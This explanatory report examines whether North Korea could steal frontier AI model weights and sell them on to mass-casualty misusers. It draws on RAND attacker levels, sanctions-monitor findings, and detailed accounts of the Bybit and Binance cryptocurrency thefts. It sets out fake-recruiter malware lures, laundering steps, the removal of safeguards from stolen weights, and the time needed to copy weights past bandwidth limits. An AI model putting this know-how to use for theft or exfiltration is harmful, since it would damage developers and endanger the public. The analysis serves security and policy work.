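# North Korea and stolen AI models: would a state that steals for money also sell what it steals?

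## Those who can steal a frontier model and those who would kill with it

North Korea has been under United Nations sanctions since 2006 because of its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. It pays for part of those programmes by stealing online, mainly cryptocurrency. It has also sold missiles to other governments and helped Syria build a nuclear reactor. Given this history, North Korea might also steal and sell AI models. The most capable models are computer files, so whoever steals one can sell copies of it, and some of the buyers might want to kill large numbers of people. There is no public evidence that North Korea has stolen a leading AI model so far.

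### Model weights and safeguards

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its job well, and by the end they contain most of what the developer has paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research institute RAND (2024) published after interviewing some thirty experts, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A model of that class takes up terabytes of storage, which would fit on a few hard drives but would be hard to move over a network unnoticed. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time.

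Most people use a frontier model through a website or an app, and the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can put safeguards between the user and the model. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters questions and answers, monitors accounts for misuse and bans offenders. Determined users sometimes get past these safeguards, but someone who gets dangerous advice through an ordinary account leaves a record at the company and loses access once the company notices the misuse or fixes the weakness.

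A thief who has the weights can run the model on other computers, without the developer's filters, monitoring or bans. Refusal training is harder to escape because it is part of the weights, but further training can undo it. Esvelt (2023) noted that people had already done this to some published models within days of their release. RAND listed only two other things a thief would need, computing power and the model's architecture, which is how the weights fit together. It estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of text. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

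The loss is also permanent. Although a company can close an account, it cannot recall a stolen copy of a model or know how many more copies exist. According to RAND, a model that was among the most capable of its time had leaked irreversibly at least once by 2024, and arguably twice. Its examples were models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A stolen model therefore gives its holder an advantage only to the extent that it is better than the best of these open-weight models.

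### The gap

Weight theft worries people less than it might because the attackers most able to steal a frontier model are not the ones most likely to kill with it. The most able are governments, which have a good deal to lose. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick list of possible motives, thinks a state is unlikely to put a stolen model on the internet because exposure of the theft would hurt it diplomatically. The developer could prove the theft if it had trained the model to respond in an unusual way to a secret passphrase, which it could then type into the suspect copy. Banerjee considers a successful theft by weaker attackers very unlikely, and would worry more about states even if it became plausible.

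People who would use a model to help kill large numbers (mass-casualty misusers) seem like poor thieves by comparison. A small group that needs a chatbot's help to make a biological weapon probably cannot break into a frontier AI company either. The number and competence of such people are disputed, and both greatly affect any estimate of harm. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes much expert debate about how seriously to take them, especially lone attackers. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* guesses that freely available models at the dangerous capability level it considers would raise the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. With a death toll of about 30 million, that comes to more than 30,000 expected deaths a year. The piece calls this figure quite uncertain because it depends so much on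 the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists.

The gap between the actors able to steal frontier weights and the actors who would kill with them protects people only if nobody in the first group passes a model to the second. The usual reasons for expecting this are weaker than they look. Banerjee's point about diplomatic consequences concerns a public release, which everyone would notice. A private sale is much less visible, and a developer cannot enter a passphrase into a copy it doesn't know exists. Banerjee does consider sales, but assumes that the only buyers would be other states competing in AI.

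### Five levels of attacker

Sorting people who steal model weights by capability goes back to RAND's 2024 report, which defined five levels of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at SL3, for instance, can probably stop an OC3 operation but not a stronger one. The OC levels apply to single operations, so the same intelligence agency can run a cheap OC2 attack one week and an OC4 attack the next. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints and uses these definitions.

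| Level | People and time | Maximum budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on a low-priority job |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or one insider with less money and skill but good access | $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
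| OC4 | A hundred specialists with state backing, for a year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

In these terms the gap lies between OC3 and OC4. Well-resourced terrorist organisations are at OC3, and state-sponsored groups begin at OC4. The defences of the AI companies seem to stop at about the same place. attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. If that is right, a terrorist group would probably fail to steal the weights and a state might well succeed, and public safety would depend on what the state did next. Even SL3 may flatter the companies. The same article describes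 a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model on limited release. (Using a model without permission is a lesser thing than copying its weights.)

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that standard products could not defend a system connected to the internet against a determined and capable state. A later RAND study looked at the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries for ways to make AI developers follow security rules. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a standard meant to withstand the top level of attack, but publishing a standard does not secure a data centre. According to *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, the leading laboratories are not protected against a state that makes them a priority,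 and are not on track to have SL5 available. In *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, ailabwatch complained that Anthropic's security standard at the time excluded insiders with access to the systems that process weights. The exclusion matters because an outsider can often become an insider by hacking an employee.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme from weights to the techniques used in building models. They mention in passing that a thief without the chips or engineers to exploit a stolen technique might sell it to someone who has them. Techniques would then go to stronger actors, but weights could also go to weaker ones, because the buyer gets a finished model and does not have to train anything.

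### Who does the hacking in North Korea

The most detailed official account of the hackers is the MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). Eleven states set up the MSMT, or Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, in October 2024: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, its reporting replaces that of the UN panel of experts, which ended in April 2024 after a Russian veto.

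Most of the expertise is in the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency. According to *Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026), the bureau was formed in 2009 through a merger of older intelligence agencies and reports directly to the leader, Kim Jong Un. It recently changed its name. The Korea Times' *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability* (2025) covered the first official mention of a "General Reconnaissance Information Bureau", though most of the literature still uses the old name.

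The MSMT counts at least seven hacking groups inside the Bureau. Four belong to its 110 Research Institute, which probably has the most staff and concentrates on raising money. One of the four, Temp.Hermit, is known for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and for WannaCry, a 2017 outbreak of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment). Two others, TraderTraitor and CryptoCore, grew out of a team the Bureau formed in 2016 or 2017 to steal cryptocurrency. The fourth, Citrine Sleet, has spread malware through a fake cryptocurrency trading application.

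Kimsuky, a spying group, belongs to another unit, the 63 Research Center. It sends deceptive emails to South Korean and American officials, journalists and foreign-policy researchers to read their documents and correspondence. Andariel, which is under Office 970, targets technical secrets at defence, aerospace and nuclear companies, and has also used ransomware against American hospitals. Of these groups, Andariel has the experience closest to stealing a valuable design from a well-defended company, while the 110 Research Institute has the strongest record of turning break-ins into cash.

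North Korea also has IT workers who take remote technology jobs under false identities and send their pay home. The defence ministry, the atomic energy ministry, the munitions department and a secretive party office that manages money for the leadership all run teams of them. The MSMT found delegations in at least eight countries, with 1,000 to 1,500 workers in China alone. Their main job is to earn wages, but Clifford and colleagues found some searching their employers' internal documents, apparently when the opportunity arose. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes one who got an interview at an AI-focused organisation through a recruiter in Florida and fed the interviewer's questions to a chatbot during the call.

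Some of these bodies also sell weapons. The defence ministry's Bureau 53 trades in advanced conventional arms and also runs IT-worker companies. The Reconnaissance General Bureau has used a front company called Green Pine for illicit arms deals. A North Korean unit with a stolen model to sell could therefore easily find colleagues who have foreign customers.

It is less clear who would decide on such a sale. One MSMT member assesses that Kim probably has a direct line to individual hacking units when an operation is important enough. Clifford and colleagues describe a looser system, in which Kim keeps the agencies competing for favour and spying units steal money on the side to fund themselves. The first account suggests that only the leader could approve something as risky as selling a frontier model, while under the second, a unit might try it because it needs the money.

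News reports often call all of these hackers "Lazarus Group". The MSMT considers the name imprecise and uses it only for the four groups under the 110 Research Institute. Clifford and colleagues divide the old Lazarus label into six groups. Four are the same, and the other two are Moonstone Sleet, whose place in the hierarchy the MSMT could not confirm, and Famous Chollima, a label for hacking linked to the IT workers. So a headline about Lazarus may be about thieves, spies or people with fake CVs, and one group's skill is weak evidence of another's.

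### How good they are, and who is judging

The MSMT judges that North Korea's hacking programme operates "at a sophistication approaching the cyber programs of China and Russia" and calls the country "highly risk-acceptant". The comparison with China and Russia is important for everything that follows, but the public evidence for it is slight. A footnote attributes it to information from participating states, without giving a measure of sophistication or examples that would let a reader check it.

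The MSMT is also not neutral, since its members, which include South Korea, all want the sanctions enforced. But it says it checked its material against multiple sources, and its total for thefts in 2024 excludes those it could not attribute to North Korea with a high degree of certainty. It also drew on private security companies, including Sekoia, which later co-produced *Beyond Lazarus*. The two accounts are therefore not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

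Pyongyang denies the accusations. In August 2026 its foreign ministry called American and allied claims about its cyber activities unfounded, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea says US-led cyber threat warnings are bid to smear its* (2026). Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (2026) reports that Pyongyang dismissed the MSMT the next month as a US-backed "ghost group", though that dispute was about labourers abroad. In October it attacked a statement by eleven countries and the European Union that relied on the MSMT's findings. The passages quoted in The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) criticise the motives of the sanctioning states but do not contest any particular finding. The MSMT is probably reliable on who belongs to which unit and on the larger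 thefts, where companies can check its work. It is probably less reliable on broad comparisons such as the one with China and Russia.

RAND's 2024 analysis does not assign North Korea a level, but its definitions suggest OC4 for a serious operation by the 110 Research Institute or Andariel, because both are experienced state groups with state protection. RAND repeats an estimate that North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million on cyber operations, apparently per year. That figure is rough and goes back to a 2015 BBC interview with a defector. Taken at face value, it would pay for 40 to 80 operations a year at the full OC4 budget, while RAND credits the top cyber nations with more than 100. A single OC5 operation could cost more than the annual sum. OC5 also requires skills years ahead of public knowledge, and nothing in the MSMT's wording suggests that North Korea has them. An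 IT worker hired by an AI company would count as an insider, which is OC3.

On that reading, a company at SL3 has a fair chance of stopping a North Korean employee who tries to copy the weights but a poor chance of stopping a year-long effort by one of the Bureau's better units.

### The argument in six premises

North Korea would connect these two groups if it stole frontier weights and passed them, directly or through others, to people who would use them for mass killing. Six things must be true for that to happen, and the sections below test them in turn.

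1. North Korea can take the weights. Being good at robbing cryptocurrency exchanges does not settle this, since a frontier model is a much larger object and its owner guards it differently.
2. It would think them worth taking. Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* argues that it would want the next model, because breaking into exchanges takes a great deal of human labour at every stage. Against that, the same hackers could spend their time stealing money.
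3. It would sell the weights or rent out access to them, and not only keep them. Unlike a missile, a model stays with the seller after the sale. But each copy that leaves the country makes it more likely that the developer finds out.
4. The buyers would include mass-casualty misusers, at first or second hand. A sale to another government that keeps the model to itself would not be enough.
5. Fear of punishment would not stop it. The diplomatic cost that Banerjee expects to restrain most states may weigh less on one that is already under heavy sanctions, though North Korea still has allies it could embarrass and a regime it wants to preserve.
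6. The recipient could run the model, and would gain something from it that no free download offers. A group without suitable computers gains nothing from a terabyte of numbers, and neither does a group that could have had much the same help from an open-weight model.

The argument needs all six premises to be true, so moderate doubt about each one makes it much less likely to hold. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 26%. At 50% each, it would be under 2%. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Even a low probability would not settle the matter, because the harm could be very large.

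The premises also affect one another. If a model were extremely useful for North Korea's own thefts, it would be well worth stealing, which supports the second premise, but the regime might then keep it secret, which weakens the third. A rich buyer who ordered a model in advance would strengthen both premises.

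## How North Korea steals money online

The first premise, that North Korea can take a frontier model's weights, rests largely on its hackers' record of stealing money. In ten years they have moved from banks to cryptocurrency exchanges. Their best-known thefts have grown from $81 million, taken from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, to about $6.3 billion, taken from Binance in October 2026.

### From banks to cryptocurrency

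The Bangladesh theft depended on SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment orders. The hackers used the central bank's computers to order the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's account there. Banks stopped most of the payments, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines.

Accounts differ on which unit was responsible. The MSMT names Temp.Hermit. Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, names APT38, an older label. Greig cites Michael Barnhart of the security company DTEX, who says APT38 split into several groups, including TraderTraitor, after its success. The MSMT agrees that TraderTraitor and CryptoCore were formerly called APT38, but it traces them to the team that the Reconnaissance General Bureau formed in 2016 or 2017 and attributes the earlier bank thefts to separate units. The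 disagreement bears on how much experience today's cryptocurrency thieves inherited from the bank robbers, but both accounts hold North Korea responsible.

A bank transfer usually passes through several institutions, any of which can hold it up, but a cryptocurrency transfer needs only a valid digital signature. Whoever controls the secret key to a wallet, which is roughly an account, can sign its coins over to another wallet within minutes, and no bank can reverse the payment. Exchanges, where customers buy, sell and store coins, can lose very large sums through one bad signature. According to the MSMT, North Korea began targeting the cryptocurrency industry around 2017, when the country's economy was getting worse and sanctions were tightening. The industry was growing fast and had weak security and little regulation.

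By 2024 the thefts were routine. The MSMT lists 31 for that year, ranging from $200,000 taken from SpaceCatch, a small company, to $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin. The three largest account for about 70% of the year's total, so North Korea's income from theft depends heavily on a few large thefts.

Several of those successes came through a supplier. Many exchanges pay a specialist company to look after their keys and provide software for approving transfers. This should make theft harder, but a hacker who gets into the supplier may be able to reach its customers and avoid their transfer limits. In the DMM case, someone from TraderTraitor posed as a recruiter on LinkedIn and sent an employee of the supplier, Ginco, files disguised as a pre-interview test. The files infected the employee's computer, and a few months later the hackers used it to alter transfer requests from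 DMM. The exchange never recovered and announced its closure that December.

The Indian exchange WazirX lost about $230 million in July 2024 even though its wallet required four signatures, three from its own staff and one from a supplier called Liminal. Investigators found no sign that anyone had broken into the three WazirX devices. Security researchers suspect that the hackers changed the request so that the signers unknowingly approved something else. That explanation is still speculative, but seven months later TraderTraitor used much the same method against Bybit.

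### Bybit, February 2025

Bybit, based in Dubai, was by some estimates the second-largest exchange in the world. It kept much of its customers' money in a cold wallet, which stays offline except when funds are moving. Several people had to approve each transfer, using a web page run by a supplier called Safe{Wallet}. The MSMT gives this sequence:

1. In early February 2025 the hackers emailed one of Safe{Wallet}'s developers. They probably posed as recruiters and sent code disguised as a pre-employment test.
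2. Running the code probably gave them control of the developer's computer, and through it they entered the company's internal network.
3. There they found active session tokens for the company's Amazon cloud account. A session token is a temporary credential that a computer keeps after its user has logged in, and a thief can use it to act as that user.
4. On 21 February they used the cloud account to add malicious code to the approval page. Bybit's signers saw a routine internal transfer, but the request they approved gave the hackers control of the program that governed the cold wallet.

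The hackers stole nearly $1.5 billion, the largest known cryptocurrency theft up to then. The theft came at most three weeks after the first email, and they never had to break into Bybit itself. The MSMT's wording makes clear that it partly inferred the first two steps. It also found that at least one other North Korean group had been studying how to manipulate the same page. That group may have helped, or may have been after the same money.

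Bybit covered its customers' losses and offered rewards to anyone who helped recover the coins.

### Drift, KelpDAO and Bitget

Three large thefts came before Binance in 2026. On 1 April hackers took about $285 million from Drift Protocol, a trading platform on the Solana network. *Drift Protocol Exploit*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a long effort to win people's trust, partly by building relationships in person. Drift attributed the theft to Citrine Sleet, so TraderTraitor is not the only North Korean group that can steal hundreds of millions of dollars.

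Citrine Sleet studies its targets carefully. In 2024 it stole $50 million from the company Radiant Capital. According to the MSMT, one of its members messaged a Radiant developer on Telegram, posing as a former contractor who was starting a new career and wanted comments on some work. The message linked to a convincing copy of the contractor's website, and a real document opened on the developer's screen while malware installed itself.

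Later in April someone stole nearly $300 million from KelpDAO, another cryptocurrency business. The FBI blames TraderTraitor, according to Greig (2026), *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. The exchange Bitget lost more than $387 million in October and blamed North Korean hackers.

### Binance, October 2026

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, published its account of the theft on 3 November, five days after it happened. Most of what follows comes from that account.

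The campaign began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets searched online for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then, the hackers had learned what the engineer's job was and who else was on the team (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

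In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. A supposed project director at a company that did not exist messaged the engineer on a recruitment site. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, a small cryptocurrency blog's detailed review of Binance's account, describes two interviews. In the first, someone posing as a human-resources representative shared personal social media posts to seem friendly. In the second, a supposed chief executive asked the engineer to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment replaced part of a legitimate developer tool with a malicious version and opened a connection to the hackers' server, and Binance's security software did not detect it.

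On 20 October the hackers used this computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take over the machines of two more wallet engineers. One of them, the engineer from June, had a token on their computer that allowed its user to run new programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later the hackers used the token to run a script against the signing service, the system that authorises payments from Binance's hot wallets, which are connected to the internet. The hackers could get this system to sign for them, so they did not need to steal the wallets' secret keys.

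The theft took just under four hours. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, the hackers took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets. They then took funds from wallets on other networks, followed by 18,270 bitcoin. On Ethereum, an account can delegate its powers to a program, and the hackers used this feature to give their own program partial control of a Binance wallet. Binance had divided the key to that wallet among several computers so that no single thief could use it. This also meant that no single person could quickly cancel the hackers' control, so staff had to invent a procedure on the spot. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, and Binance removed the delegation at 00:10.

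Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the first transfers, of almost $400 million, alerted Binance, which began to investigate. The thieves then took about $1.4 billion in bitcoin. The total loss reached $6.34 billion, so by this account more than 90% of it came after Binance was alerted.

TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reconstructed the last stage from public transaction records. According to Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, the company estimates that the preparation took about 36 hours, starting with three small withdrawals from a service that hides where coins come from. The hackers prepared code to attack two wallets, tested it on a third, and struck four hours later. This is consistent with Binance's much longer timeline, because public transaction records don't show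 earlier steps such as fake job interviews.

### What remains uncertain about Binance

Binance's account is preliminary. The company first blamed one engineer's laptop and later found "additional points of breach". It has hired a security company to check its findings. Until that review is published, the description of its internal network comes from Binance itself, which has an obvious interest in making the attacker look highly skilled. Onchain Diary also found a small inconsistency. Binance wrote that it had replaced 98% of the missing assets by 31 October, but its own update that day had put the figure at about 90%.

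The hackers made the investigation harder by erasing traces of the original infection. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said their tools destroyed themselves as the attack went on. Some steps of the attack may therefore never become clear.

Binance has stated that the hackers used the internal AI tool to get from one computer to the others, but has not explained how. Security experts interviewed by Bloomberg think the hackers may also have used AI of their own to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive staff, mainly because recent attacks have been so complex and precise. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, notes that this is the experts' assessment and that nobody has confirmed it, which contradicts the article's own headline. Experienced people with five months to work could also have carried out a complex and precise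 attack.

The attribution to North Korea is firmer. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor within days, and the FBI published wallet addresses that it says the group was using. Kim Yo Jong, speaking for North Korea, called the accusation "absurd". The fake job interview followed by an infected coding test also matches the method the MSMT had described a year earlier, though by then another hacker could have read about it and copied it.

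### Turning stolen coins into money

Stolen coins can be hard to spend because most cryptocurrency transactions appear on a public ledger. Investigators can follow the coins from wallet to wallet, and a company that recognises them can refuse to handle them.

One theft failed at the laundering stage. In March 2024 hackers, probably North Korean IT workers, stole $62.5 million from Munchables, an online game, and returned it the next day. The game ran on a small network called Blast. Outside services would move no more than 3 ether (Ethereum's currency) off the network at a time, and Blast's own exit had a 14-day waiting period. The thieves had more than 17,000 ether, so they would have needed about 5,800 transfers through the outside services. They had cashed out $6,220. The MSMT concludes that they were better at writing software than at laundering money.

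The more experienced groups follow a laundering routine that the MSMT divides into nine steps, though they may skip some in a given theft. They first exchange what they have stolen for major currencies such as ether and bitcoin, using trading programs that do not ask for identification. They use mixers, which pool coins from many users and pay out different ones, to make the trail harder to follow, and bridges to move value from one blockchain to another. They usually hold the money for some time as bitcoin, which is difficult to freeze, and later convert it to tether, a stablecoin whose issuer keeps its price at one dollar. Private brokers, many of them in China, then take the tether and pay out ordinary currency, often into bank accounts that North Korea controls through Chinese payment cards.

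After the Binance theft, the tracing company Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains within days, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Its co-founder, Tom Robinson, thinks an ordinary program did this under human supervision, without an AI agent. An investigator at Chainalysis, another tracing company, found that the program had its next step ready as soon as money reached a wallet. A company that checks a wallet once and finds it clean may therefore accept stolen coins from it a few hours later.

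Elliptic also saw launderers creating their own worthless tokens. A launderer can set up a market in such a token and use one wallet to buy tokens there with stolen coins. The launderer then sells tokens already held in a second wallet into the same market and takes the coins out, so no money passes directly from the first wallet to the second.

North Koreans may not have been running any of this. Barnhart told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen coins to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and does so faster than other North Korean groups. He thinks people who believe they are watching North Korea move the money are actually watching the launderers. This is one researcher's account, but it fits the MSMT's finding that North Korea relies heavily on private traders in China.

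If Barnhart is right, North Korea receives less than the reported value of each theft but also carries less of the risk. If an exchange freezes the coins, a launderer who has already paid a lump sum takes the loss, whereas under a percentage deal North Korea may share it. Even with lump sums, launderers who lose money on one theft will presumably offer less for the next.

### What the authorities got back

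The recovery figures for money stolen from Binance cover frozen, seized and returned funds, which are very different. When a company freezes coins, nobody can move them, but Binance does not have them back. When a government seizes coins, it controls them under a court order. Money counts as returned only when it reaches Binance.

By 3 November about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted. Other counts range from $2.7 billion to about $3 billion, partly because prices change. On 12 November the US Justice Department announced court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of this (ABC News, *US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance*, 2026). By 2 December only $27.8 million had clearly gone back to Binance, less than 0.5% of the loss, according to the Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026).

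Binance has also replaced 98% of the missing assets, mostly from its own reserves. This protected its customers but recovered nothing from the thieves.

Freezing worked best on stablecoins, because their issuers can block them. Onchain Diary looked up the first address that received the stolen Ethereum assets and found about $2 billion in two stablecoins still there eight days after the theft. That is roughly 70% of everything frozen. The $27.8 million was also in a stablecoin, whose issuer could transfer frozen coins without the holder's consent. Bitcoin has no issuer, and several services the launderers used said they were decentralised and could not stop anyone's transactions.

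Bybit fared worse. The MSMT states that by September 2025, seven months after that theft, North Korea had converted all of the proceeds into ordinary money. Taken literally, this means that no freeze held. The response to the Binance theft therefore froze a much larger share of the stolen money, but the thieves may still end up with more. Even if Binance recovers every frozen dollar, about $3.5 billion will be gone, more than twice what Bybit lost.

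### How much in total

The published totals look inconsistent because they cover different periods and apply different tests.

| Source of the count | Period | Finding | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSMT | January 2024 to September 2025 | At least $2.84 billion | Thefts it can attribute to North Korea with high certainty |
| Chainalysis | 2021 to 2026 | More than $13 billion | Suspected North Korean hacks |
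| Chainalysis | 2026 | Almost 90% of losses | North Korea's share of all money lost to cryptocurrency hacks |
| TRM Labs | January to April 2026 | About 76% of losses | The same kind of share, before the Binance theft |

The MSMT's figure consists of $1.19 billion stolen in 2024, about 50% more than in 2023, and $1.65 billion stolen in the first nine months of 2025. The Bybit theft makes up almost nine-tenths of the 2025 amount. The four large thefts of 2026 described above add about $7.3 billion.

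Chainalysis covers a longer period and counts suspected cases, so its total should be much higher than the MSMT's. If that total includes Binance, as seems likely, the other thefts in the six years come to under $7 billion. That agrees with Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, who told Bloomberg that North Korea had taken about as much in one evening as in the previous six years combined. The two percentages are also compatible, since a theft of $6.3 billion in October would raise North Korea's share for the year.

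This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chainalysis supplied data to the MSMT and all the companies read the same public ledgers. They can measure quite accurately how much left a victim's wallets, but they need other evidence to decide who took it. Smaller figures can also be unreliable. The MSMT attributes at least $33.5 million to CryptoCore between January 2024 and May 2025 in its text, but about $82 million for the same period in its tables. This discrepancy hardly changes the overall totals, because TraderTraitor took more than 90% of the money.

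### From theft to weapons

American officials regularly say the stolen money pays for weapons. After the Binance theft, Brett Leatherman of the FBI said the regime relies on large cryptocurrency thefts to fund its illicit weapons programme. The MSMT draws the same conclusion and supports it with three kinds of evidence.

North Korea's main hacking groups belong to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, an intelligence agency that the UN has sanctioned for its role in the country's weapons programmes. This makes it plausible that the money they steal reaches those programmes, but the agency has other expenses too. Some hackers also spend what they steal on their own operations, as Andariel does with ransomware proceeds.

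The MSMT also found North Korean officials using stablecoins in purchases of military equipment and of raw materials such as copper, which is used in munitions. The weapons trade can therefore use cryptocurrency without first converting it to cash, though this doesn't show that the coins in any particular deal were stolen.

It is fairly safe to say that theft helps pay for North Korea's weapons programmes, and the strongest evidence is the amount stolen. The MSMT estimates that cryptocurrency theft brought in about a third of the country's foreign currency in 2024, counting the coins at their value when stolen and ignoring the cost of laundering. That implies a total foreign income of around $3.6 billion, which has to cover most imported parts and materials. A government that earns a third of that income from theft can spend more on missiles, whether or not it spends the stolen money itself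 on them. The public evidence does not support a precise figure for how much of the money goes to the weapons programmes.

About $3.5 billion from the Binance theft was never frozen. Before launderers take their share, that is about as much as North Korea's entire foreign income in 2024, by the same estimate. A state with that much new money has less need to sell a stolen AI model and more reason to keep its best hackers attacking exchanges.

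### Deceiving people and being found out

Almost all of these thefts began with hackers persuading an employee to open or install something. During 2024 the hacking group CryptoCore contacted more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies in over a dozen countries, posing as recruiters and personnel managers. Binance caught 57 suspected North Korean attempts against it in 2026. The hackers fail most of the time, which publicity about their successes can obscure, but one success can cover the cost of years of failed attempts.

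The deceptions have also become more elaborate. In a scheme that American investigators call FaceStealer, hackers took over a victim's account and used it to invite the victim's contacts to a video call. According to Greig, the new target joined what looked like a busy meeting, but the other participants were recordings of earlier victims. The hackers then claimed they could not hear the target and offered a link that would supposedly fix the problem but instead installed malware. They also recorded the new victim for the next call. The scheme brought in more than $400 million in 18 months. An FBI agent said it was unclear whether the scheme played a part in the Binance theft.

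North Korea seems willing to be blamed for these thefts. The FBI publicly accused it of the Bybit theft within five days, and TraderTraitor went on to steal from a larger exchange. Its hackers still erase their traces and its government still denies everything, so it does not want to be caught, but being caught has not stopped it. So far the visible penalties have been frozen cryptocurrency, court orders and more sanctions. North Korea accepts those penalties for several billion dollars, but it might not accept the penalties for helping someone commit mass murder.

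The hackers needed to take very little data in these thefts, unlike in the theft of a frontier model. At Bybit and Binance, they got a system to approve the wrong payments, and the approvals were short messages like those the systems sent every day.

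## Whether the same hackers could steal model weights

The secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet is typically 32 bytes long, short enough to copy onto a slip of paper, and a thief who can use it has the money within minutes. The weights of a frontier model can fill a trillion bytes or more. After reaching the servers that hold them, a thief must still copy out all that data, then use the model or find a buyer before making any money.

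This difference matters most once the owner notices the theft. More than 90% of the Binance loss came after the first alert, and the thieves gained from every payment that went through before the company regained control. If a company catches someone copying its weights, it can cut the connection. A thief with half the file then has very little, because the parts of a model only work together.

Model weights are easier than cryptocurrency to steal unnoticed. The victim of a cryptocurrency theft soon knows, because the coins disappear from the wallet and the transfer shows up on a public ledger. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so its owner may never find out.

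### How long the copying takes

If a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, and each takes up one byte, the file is 1 terabyte. A byte is eight bits, so a thief would have to move 8 trillion bits. That would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits (100 million bits) per second, or a little over nine days at 10 megabits per second.

Real models may well be larger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 risk report. The table also includes a 3-terabyte file as an example.

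| Speed (megabits per second) | 1 terabyte | 3 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 100 | 22 hours | 2.8 days |
| 10 | 9.3 days | 28 days |
| 1 | 93 days | 9 months |

Data centres have much faster connections than these. At 100 gigabits per second, a terabyte takes 80 seconds to copy. Without a limit on outgoing data, a thief could finish before anyone had read the first warning. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, along with a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights.

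A limit on copying speed gives defenders more time to notice a theft, though a patient thief could still get the whole file in the end. If staff have a 10% chance each day of noticing the copying, the thief has a 91% chance of finishing a 22-hour copy unnoticed, a 38% chance with a nine-day copy and a 5% chance with a 28-day copy. The 10% is invented, and the real chance may fall as the copying slows down, because a slow transfer is harder to tell from normal traffic. A model that takes nine months to copy may also no longer be a frontier model by the time the thief has it.

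North Korean hackers have shown that they can wait after breaking in. At Binance, they took over two engineers' computers nine days before the theft, which is about as long as it would take to copy a 1-terabyte model at the slower speed. But they could limit their activity during those nine days, whereas someone copying weights has to keep sending data out.

Several of Anthropic's other controls would hinder the methods used at Bybit and Binance. Employees' computers run only approved software, which should block an infected coding test. Staff with privileged cloud access must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks, so a stolen session token would be much less useful than it was to the Bybit hackers. The second employee's approval is less reassuring, because Bybit also required several approvals and the hackers tricked its signers into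 giving them.

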